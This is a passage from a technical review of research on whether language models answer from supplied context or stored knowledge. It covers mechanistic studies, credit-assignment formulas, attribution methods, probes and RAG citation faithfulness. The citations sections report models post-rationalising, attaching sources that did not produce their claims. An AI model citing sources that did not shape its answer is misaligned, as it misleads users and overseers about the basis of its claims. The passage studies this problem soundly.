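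Islam and colleagues also call the ReDeEP improvement "unstable", although a split of 172 to 99 would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.00001). They accept that ReDeEP's results suggest their stored-knowledge direction is neither the only nor a complete cause of hallucinations.

#### A few tokens can decide whether an answer is true

An average over a whole answer can hide a large effect at the few tokens that state a name or a date. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured the effect at those tokens by removing only the evidence's contribution to the output of attention. They could do this without learning any directions because that output is a sum over earlier positions.

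In one experiment, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters continued RAGTruth answers that contained real hallucinations, each cut off just before the false fact. With the evidence available as usual, the models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time. With the evidence's contribution removed, they did so 8–14% of the time. In a separate test on facts that the models had stated correctly, removing the contribution of other text left at least 96% of the facts unchanged.

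Chen and colleagues also amplified the evidence's contribution at points where a model had chosen the wrong token. At four times the normal strength, the share of continuations that stated the supported fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5%. When they instead changed the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction, the share was 25.0%. The evidence was evidently still useful at these points, but usually too weak to determine the choice.

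This could explain the small gap between the averages Islam and colleagues report. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and four of them state a false date. If the stored-knowledge share is 0.90 at those four tokens and 0.51 everywhere else, the average is only 0.52. Comparing the share at the marked tokens with the share in the rest of the same answer would be more informative than comparing whole answers.

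### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Islam and colleagues did this by adding "Give your answer by analyzing step by step" to the prompt. Compared with standard prompting, the context component at the final answer was about the same on all four datasets, while the stored-knowledge component was lower on all but OpenBookQA.

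They conclude that chain of thought reduces the model's reliance on stored knowledge, but the effect is missing on OpenBookQA. This exception is important because they learned the directions on that dataset, so the measurement should be most reliable there. OpenBookQA also depends heavily on common knowledge, which the model may have to recall however it reasons.

A model can recall a fact, write it down, and then copy it from the text when it answers. So a smaller stored-knowledge component at the answer doesn't mean that the model used less stored knowledge overall.

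In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found evidence that chain of thought draws on stored knowledge more widely. They searched for small sets of attention heads and neurons that a model needs to recall one fact in one question format, such as multiple choice or filling in a blank. The same fact depended on different sets in different formats.

In one test, Gemma-2-9B was asked which countries various landmarks are in. Removing the set for the format in use reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12–30% with chain of thought. Removing the most damaging set from another format instead reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with chain of thought. Reasoning therefore seems to help models reach versions of a fact that they don't use when answering directly.

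### Joining a fact from the text to a stored fact

Suppose a passage says that Halden Optics, an invented firm, has moved its head office to Kyoto, and a user asks which country the firm is based in. The model has to find Kyoto in the passage and recall that Kyoto is in Japan. If it does only the first step, it may answer "Kyoto" or say that the passage doesn't name a country.

Even the answer "Japan" doesn't prove that the model completed both steps, because it might have guessed from a mention of yen. A simple check is to replace Kyoto with Lyon and leave everything else unchanged. The answer should then be France.

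Cheng and colleagues tested their six models, all from 2024, on questions of this kind, using only stored facts that each model knew. The table shows how often the models chose "unknown" on biology questions about invented species. For the second column, the researchers prompted the models to combine the passage with their own knowledge. For the third, they added that the passage was not sufficient.

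| Model | No passage | Passage | Passage, told it is insufficient | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 65.8% | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 23.9% | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.1% | 58.5% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 40.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 28.6% |

Adding a passage with half of the required information made every model except o1 more likely to answer "unknown". The comparison with no passage is a little misleading, since a model that has no information about an invented species should answer "unknown". Some models instead guessed the species' properties from its name.

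The last column is better evidence of a failure to use stored knowledge. Llama 3.1-70B almost never answered "unknown" when the prompt contained both facts, so it could combine them. It had also shown that it had stored the second fact. When the prompt contained only the passage, it still answered "unknown" to 63% of the questions.

Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers to questions that Llama 3.1-70B got wrong with the passage but right without it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer choices, and it sometimes wrote that it had too little information. They suggest, but did not test, that this behavior comes from post-training, where examples can typically be answered from either the supplied text or the model's own knowledge and rarely need both.

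Having the model write down the stored fact first may help. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a simpler setting, where the passage was irrelevant and the model needed only its own knowledge. Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" 55% of the time when told to combine the passage with its own knowledge, and 2% when told to state its own knowledge before answering.

The passage may not be the only obstacle, because models also fail to join two stored facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on two-step questions without a passage. When the model knew both facts separately, it answered 609 questions correctly and 420 incorrectly. Elhelo and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that a fact depends on different heads and neurons when it is the second step of a question than when the model is asked for it directly. A model that knows Kyoto is in Japan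 may therefore still fail to use that fact in a chain.

#### Reasoning about unfamiliar names

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that stored knowledge still helps models when the answer can be worked out from the document, although the results of Cheng and colleagues might suggest that models largely stop using it when given a passage. *MemoReason* used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. It compared them with ten altered versions of each document, which replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the altered text consistent so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties.

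All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the altered documents when the question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B lost 4.8 points on both arithmetic and questions about time, and 11.3 on other inferences. The largest drop for any model and question type was 15.7 points.

But the models also did worse on some questions that required no reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on questions whose answers were stated in the document, the same as its average loss on the reasoning questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 9.3 points on the stated-answer questions and 8.1 on the reasoning questions. At least in these models, familiar content seems to help with reading as much as with reasoning.

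When the models failed on an altered document, they rarely gave the original answer, so they were not mainly repeating memorised answers instead of reasoning. Familiar names may make it easier to keep track of who did what, or to rule out implausible answers. Invented names could also be harder to process for reasons largely unrelated to stored facts, such as being split into more tokens.

### When a model really chains two lookups

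A model can give the right answer to a two-step question without using the result of the first step in the second. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, trained small models to see when they learn to do so. A typical prompt links Anna to Oslo and Oslo to Norway, and the model must connect Anna to Norway. Both links are in the prompt, so the researchers could change either one.

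In the table, a stage is a group of layers that can look up one item in the prompt. On new chains, the models chose between two candidates, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, fixed set of chains | 100% | 49% |
| Two stages, single lookups only | 51% | 49% |
| Final answers only, from scratch | 100% | 51% |
| Two stages, trained on intermediate and final answers | 100% | 98% |

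Only the last model learned a general way to chain lookups. When Cheng, Xu and colleagues replaced its intermediate result with another, the correct answer's lead changed by about 19 logits. The same replacement had almost no effect on the other models.

Extra layers alone were not enough for harder tasks, where the model had to follow a series of changes. Two-stage models trained only on final answers scored 26–51% on these tasks. Training them to produce the right intermediate result raised this to 97–100%. A one-stage model trained to write that result as a token did equally well, which suggests why chain of thought can help.

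One of the failed models is especially relevant to the Kyoto question. It was trained on prompts in which the first link varied but the second was always the same, and it learned to read the first link from the prompt and store the second in its weights. It scored 98% on familiar pairs even when the researchers blocked the second link in the prompt, and 0% when they changed that link.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues treat this as a shortcut because the model ignores part of the prompt, but it is the right way to answer the Kyoto question. A model can therefore learn to combine context with stored knowledge using one lookup in the prompt, without learning to chain two lookups there. Larger models may not learn either skill in the same way. When the researchers continued training a 318-million-parameter model on artificial chains, it still had difficulty with ordinary prose.

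### Where the second lookup happens

The clearest evidence that lookups happen in sequence comes from a model trained for the task. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked the probabilities of the intermediate and final answers through the model's layers. By layer 5, the intermediate answer had become highly probable at the word for the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more probable at the word for the second relation. The model appears to finish the first lookup before it starts the second.

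The order is less clear in models trained on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could read each answer from a hidden state. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject's name, and the final answer appeared at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

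Liu and colleagues argue that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. An answer that is readable very early may still be a guess. A question that asks for a continent, for example, has few possible answers, so the model could favour one before working through the chain. The result is good evidence against a fixed layer for each step, but it doesn't show that the model has completed the last lookup by layer 4.

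In both studies, every fact came from the model's weights. When the first fact comes from a passage, the model could reach the second by at least two routes. It could recall Japan while processing "Kyoto" in the passage, and attention could later carry "Japan" to the end of the question. Or attention could carry "Kyoto" there first, and later layers could then recall Japan. The second route might leave few layers for recall. In the conflicts Minder and colleagues studied, patching only the last eight of Llama's 32 layers was enough to switch the answer taken from the passage.

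Patchscopes could show whether Japan first becomes readable at "Kyoto" or at the end of the question. Patching could then test whether the model uses that information there.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a design that would also help test the measurements of Islam and colleagues. Its questions require combining a fact in a long text with general knowledge, such as what a drink contains. In one version the model must recall the general fact, in another the text states it, and in a third the text states something false, such as that black coffee contains steamed milk. If the two directions track the sources, the context component should rise when the text states the general fact, and the stored-knowledge component should fall if the model stops recalling it. The separate components would be more useful here than the shares, because there is no single correct way to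 divide credit for an answer that needs both facts.

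## When we can tell which source an answer came from

Steering lets a researcher choose which source a model answers from, but people who use these models usually have an answer and want to know where it came from. If an airline's chatbot states a refund rule, the airline needs to know whether the rule came from its policy document or from the model's weights. An answer's provenance is the source it depended on. A source can agree with an answer without having helped produce it.

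### What removing a source can show

One test is to remove a source and see whether the model still gives the answer. This reveals more for some questions than for others. In the table, 1 means the model answers correctly with the sources named at the top, and 0 means it doesn't.

| Passage and question | Neither source | Context only | Stored knowledge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Optics has moved to Kyoto. Which city is it in? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
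| The capital of France is Paris. What is the capital of France? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana was born in France. What is the capital of the country where Ana was born? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Halden Optics is invented, so the model can only get the answer from the passage. The model fails when we remove the passage, which confirms that the answer came from there. We could identify the source just as clearly for a question that only stored knowledge can answer.

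In the capital of France example, removing either source alone doesn't change the answer. Taken literally, the test gives neither source any credit, even though the model would fail if both were removed. In the Ana example, removing either source makes the model fail, so each gets full credit for the same answer.

Better measurements of the outcome can't solve this, because the table already lists every possible outcome. Experiments on the model's internals can sometimes show more. For example, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL mostly copied a true capital from the prompt when it could also have recalled that capital from memory. But even if we understood the whole computation, we still wouldn't know how to divide the credit for Ana's answer between the prompt and stored knowledge.

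Researchers also have trouble measuring how a model would answer from context alone, because they can't delete a single fact from its weights. They therefore use invented names, or compare a model before and after it learns a fact. Tracing an answer back through the weights takes a lot of computation and may not show which source it came from. Augenstein reports that searching for influential training examples and searching for influential neurons gave different explanations of the same predictions.

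### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, a rule from game theory, divide a joint result among its contributors. The rule adds the contributors in every possible order and averages what each one adds when it joins. Two sources can join in only two orders, so the calculation is short:

context's credit = ½ × (context only − neither) + ½ × (both − stored knowledge only)

For Halden Optics, this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so the context gets all the credit. For the capital of France, it gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. For Ana, it gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

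The France and Ana questions get the same even split, although the model could answer the France question from either source alone and needs both for the Ana question. The split also depends on the rule chosen for assigning credit. A different rule might credit the passage only with what it adds to stored knowledge, which would give it a share of 0 for France and 1 for Ana. Both rules are valid, but they measure different things. The shares that Islam and colleagues calculate from their learned subspace are ambiguous in the same way, since an even split could mean either that one source was enough or that both were needed.

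A second number can distinguish the two cases:

interaction = both − context only − stored knowledge only + neither

This value is 0 for Halden Optics, −1 for France and +1 for Ana. It is negative when the sources can replace each other and positive when they depend on each other.

The same formulas work with probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 with neither source, 0.6 with the context, 0.7 with stored knowledge and 0.9 with both. The credit for the context is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35, and the credit for stored knowledge is 0.45. The interaction is −0.3, so the sources partly overlap. The four probabilities are still more informative than the two credits.

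### Comparing answers with and without the context

Since an experimenter can always delete the context, many methods compare a model's output probabilities with and without it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, summarise the difference in a persuasion score:

persuasion score = Σ p(answer with context) × log [p(answer with context) / p(answer without context)]

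The sum runs over all possible answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose a model assigns 90% to Paris and 10% to London without context. A false passage changes these to 20% and 80%, which gives a score of 1.36 with natural logarithms. A true passage raises Paris to 99%, which gives a score of only 0.07. The second score is low because the model was already so confident in Paris that the passage could hardly change the probabilities. The model may still have copied "Paris" from the passage, so the low score doesn't show that it ignored the text.

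Du and colleagues average the score over many contexts to measure susceptibility, or how easily context changes a model's answers about a particular person, place or thing. They tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact. For 73 of them, Pythia-6.9B was significantly less susceptible about real names than invented ones on questions that don't ask for a yes or no. This fits the evidence that models resist false statements more strongly when the subject is familiar.

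The score is an imperfect guide to whether the model adopts the answer in the context. For 59% of the kinds of fact, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. With yes-or-no questions, this was true for only 34%. Du and colleagues also computed the score from only the probabilities of the next token, so it can miss the difference between answers that start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" may.

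The score also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. If a model starts with Paris and London at 50% each, a passage that raises Paris to 90% gets the same score as one that raises London to 90%. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds a target answer. The simplest version of its score is the change in that answer's probability. With London as the target, the two passages score −0.4 and +0.4. But a passage that supports an answer the model already gives with high confidence still scores near zero.

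It is also possible to amplify the difference without knowing which source the model would have used. This is the idea behind context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each token, the method runs the model with and without the context and combines the logits:

new score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

Suppose Paris scores 12 with the context and 13 without it, while London scores 11 and 6. Paris would normally win. With α = 1, Paris gets 24 − 13 = 11 and London gets 22 − 6 = 16, so London wins. CSKS uses a similar subtraction between two small models.

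On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that followed the altered passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the unaltered questions, it raised accuracy in most models but lowered it from 85.5% to 82.5% in the largest FLAN-T5 model, which had trained on that dataset. Researchers are still developing such contrastive methods, as in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Removing passages after the model has learned the facts

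When a prompt contains several passages, a single comparison can't show which of them mattered. Context attribution methods give each passage its own score, usually by removing passages and measuring how much less probable the response becomes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four of these:

- **AttriBoT** approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time.
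- **ContextCite** removes random sets of passages and fits a simple additive model to the results.
- **TracLLM** splits the context into smaller and smaller groups, keeping the highest-scoring ones.
- **TokenShapley** calculates Shapley-style values from similarities between hidden states.

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a collection of cybersecurity documents to control what the models knew. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, asked without any passages, from 42.2% to 76.6% in LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% in Qwen3-8B. The researchers then gave the models six passages for each question, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of training.

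Each method ranked the passages once for the original model and once for the fine-tuned one. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where identical rankings score 1. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest agreement was barely above chance.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way before and after training, because a passage that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned the fact. But a removal score measures what a passage adds for a particular model, which should fall when the model no longer needs it. The change is a mistake only if we interpret the score as a measure of support. Some of the change may also come from fine-tuning itself, and fine-tuning a model on unrelated documents would help test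 this.

The researchers next tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents. They assumed that removing a passage would have little effect if the model had already learned its contents. Every method's accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, and the best result was 52%.

This is good evidence that these scores can't identify what a model has learned, but weaker evidence about whether they can show where an answer came from. The labels show which documents a passage came from, but not whether the answer depended on it. For this test, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so it didn't need any of the six it was given, including the three from unfamiliar documents.

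Their explanation for the failure is still convincing. Removing text from a prompt doesn't remove the same information from the weights. The usual evaluations of attribution methods also remove passages and measure changes in probability, so they can't reveal the problem.

### Reading the source from hidden states

A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, doesn't need to remove anything while the model answers. Training one does require examples with known sources. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created these with a procedure called AttriWiki, which starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

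1. Select up to three names from a passage.
2. Test whether the model can recall each name without the passage, using three kinds of prompt. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, remove it everywhere from the passage. The model then has to recall it, so label the example "stored knowledge".
4. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in and remove a different one. The model then has to read the name, so label the example "context".
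5. Ask the model to complete a sentence with the name, and record its hidden states.

This avoids knowledge conflicts and produces only examples in which one source is enough. The best simple linear probe, which learned how much weight to give each layer, had macro-F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two labels and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

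Part of this may reflect the wording of the passages. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, perhaps because well-known names tend to appear in different kinds of passage. The probes did much better than that, so they must use something else as well. The labels leave several possibilities, because the training examples fill only two of four boxes:

| | Name in the prompt | Name removed |
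|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the name** | not in the training data | labelled "stored knowledge" |
| **Model doesn't know the name** | labelled "context" | not in the training data |

A probe could score well by detecting which source the model uses, whether the model has stored knowledge about the name, or whether the name is in the prompt. High accuracy on new examples of the same kind doesn't show which of these the probe detects.

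Without further training, the probe was 92% to almost 100% accurate on two other collections of questions. But every question in one collection came with a passage that contained the answer, and the other collection had no passages, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also do well.

Brink and colleagues therefore paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified the answers as coming from stored knowledge 92% of the time, so it isn't merely detecting that a passage is present. When the irrelevant text contained the answer word, the probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and that of a more complex probe fell to 54%. The word's presence in the prompt evidently influences the classification.

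They also tested the probe on cases where the model has stored the answer and the passage also contains it. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from context. This is good evidence that it doesn't simply detect whether the model has stored the fact. But these cases have no independent labels, so we can't tell how many of the classifications are right. A probe that detected whether the model had a relevant answer to copy would give much the same result.

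On questions where the context contradicted the model's stored knowledge, so that the answer showed which source the model had used, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81. An earlier probe that Tighidet and colleagues had trained on conflicts scored 0.64 to 0.76. This is the best evidence that the newer probe detects something about source selection, although its scores varied considerably between kinds of fact. In Mistral, it scored 0.84 on geography and only 0.37 on companies and their products.

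### Citations written after the answer

Many systems that retrieve documents also cite them, and readers naturally assume that a statement came from the document cited for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement.

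Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from stored knowledge and then cited a document that matched. The answer and the citation would be the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second kind of citation post-rationalised, and report that up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were post-rationalised.

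Researchers have planted words from a model's answer in a passage that the answer hadn't cited, to see whether the model would then cite that passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this test with more controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article was still in the prompt.

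In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a set of web passages. Three models trained from it with rewards for correct answers had broadly similar rates. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points, so this training didn't greatly improve the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why the test needs a version without the planted words. When they put the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another claim, the model cited that passage 79–90% of the time, compared with 100% without the planted words. The planting made the citation less common, but the 79–90% rate alone would have looked like a large increase.

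These experiments are strong evidence that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but much weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned about Heath Ledger from the article and then chosen its citation by looking for similar words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that one model with 8 billion parameters produced answers and citations through parallel processes, which supports this possibility. To find where the answer came from, an experimenter has to change the information that the answer depends on.

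### Replacing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested which source an answer came from by changing numbers, mostly dates. They found a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. They labelled the claim as coming from context if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one. They discarded most answers that contained both values or neither.

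For example, the altered passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that date. The iPhone answer is absurd, but its citation correctly identifies the source of the date.

Abbas and colleagues asked six models 800 questions each. The last column shows how often a model repeated the false value but also gave the true one and objected to the source:

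| Model | Claims from memory | Answers that objected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% |

All but the two smallest models gave citations for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from context. Checking whether a claim has a citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether it came from memory or context.

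The rates depend heavily on how the researchers altered the passages. At first, they changed the text but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. Correcting this lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% in Llama. Any study that replaces names or dates could make the same mistake.

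Qwen2.5-7B also kept its original answer more often when the false date was further from the true one. It did so 4.6% of the time when the dates were 2 to 5 years apart, and 16.3% of the time when they were 120 to 200 years apart. Abbas and colleagues count the 14-billion-parameter model's objections as answers from context because the model repeats the false value, but a model can object only if it has also used what it knows. Leaving these cases out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

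More fundamentally, the edit creates a conflict between the passage and the weights, so the test shows which source the model follows when they disagree, rather than which one supplied the original date. Before the edit, the two usually agreed, so either could have supplied it. A model that first recalled the date from its weights might still accept a different one when the passages contradict it. Abbas and colleagues recognise this, and say their measure is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance in general.

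#### What the detectors detect

Replacing values requires another full answer, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They compared ten methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen claim from context. A score of 0.5 is chance. The table groups the main methods by what they measure, with averages over the six models:

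| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of the context on probabilities at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| Effect of the context on the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Measuring at the disputed value works better than measuring across the whole sentence, because most words in the sentence have nothing to do with the date. But the researchers already knew where that value was. When the detector had to search all the numbers in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

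The last row comes from an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Three other entailment models did little better. Abbas and colleagues say such checks fail because a model that answers from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. This is a good reason to expect failure in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the result here, because the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory. A careful reader could have caught the mismatch, but the entailment models evidently failed to detect changed dates.

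More importantly, the model's confidence in a value was informative only when the researchers removed the context. With the context present, its confidence was similar for remembered dates and dates read from the passage. This suggests that the detector mostly measures whether the model already knew the date.

Prior knowledge makes an answer from memory more likely, but the model usually follows the context anyway. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any context for 220 claims, and 13.2% of its answers to these came from memory, compared with 2.9% for the 205 claims where it couldn't. In the other 191 of the 220 cases, it followed the altered passages even though it knew the original value. The detector's AUROC among these 220 claims was only 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal shows what the model knew rather than which source it used.

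When few claims come from memory, even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 48 claims correctly and 184 incorrectly, so about one flag in five is right. In the study, at most 45% of flags were right for any model. Flagging could still be worthwhile if missing a claim from memory is much worse than checking a sound one.

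Abbas and colleagues didn't test probes of hidden states, which may contain information that the output probabilities lack. Running the AttriWiki probe on their 220 known claims would be a useful test. The model has stored the value for each of these claims, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting whether a value is stored.

### When a verdict is reliable

We can be fairly confident that an answer came from context if the model fails to give it without the passage, even when we reword the question several ways, and if the answer changes when we edit the passage. Invented facts and events after the end of training make good tests. The edit has to cover every place where the original answer appears, including titles and the question. We should also rerun the model on the unedited passage to see how often the answer changes without an edit.

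We can be similarly confident that an answer came from memory if nothing in the prompt contains or implies it and the model gives the same answer without the prompt's documents. When the prompt and the model's memory directly conflict, an answer that matches only one of them usually shows which one the model followed, but not what it would have used if they had agreed.

We can't reliably tell which source an answer came from when a passage repeats a fact the model has already stored. A removal score near zero could then mean that the passage was irrelevant, that the model had stored the fact, or that another passage repeated it. Probes can still be used to classify the source in these cases, but nobody yet has an independent way to check the result. This is a serious limitation because retrieved passages seldom contradict a model's stored knowledge.

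For answers like the one about Ana, it is better to check the source of each fact separately, by changing her birthplace in the passage and by asking for the capital alone. A single label for the whole answer would be wrong, and a percentage would depend on the rule for dividing credit. Where both sources contain the whole answer, a system could answer the question with and without the passage and report that either source was enough.
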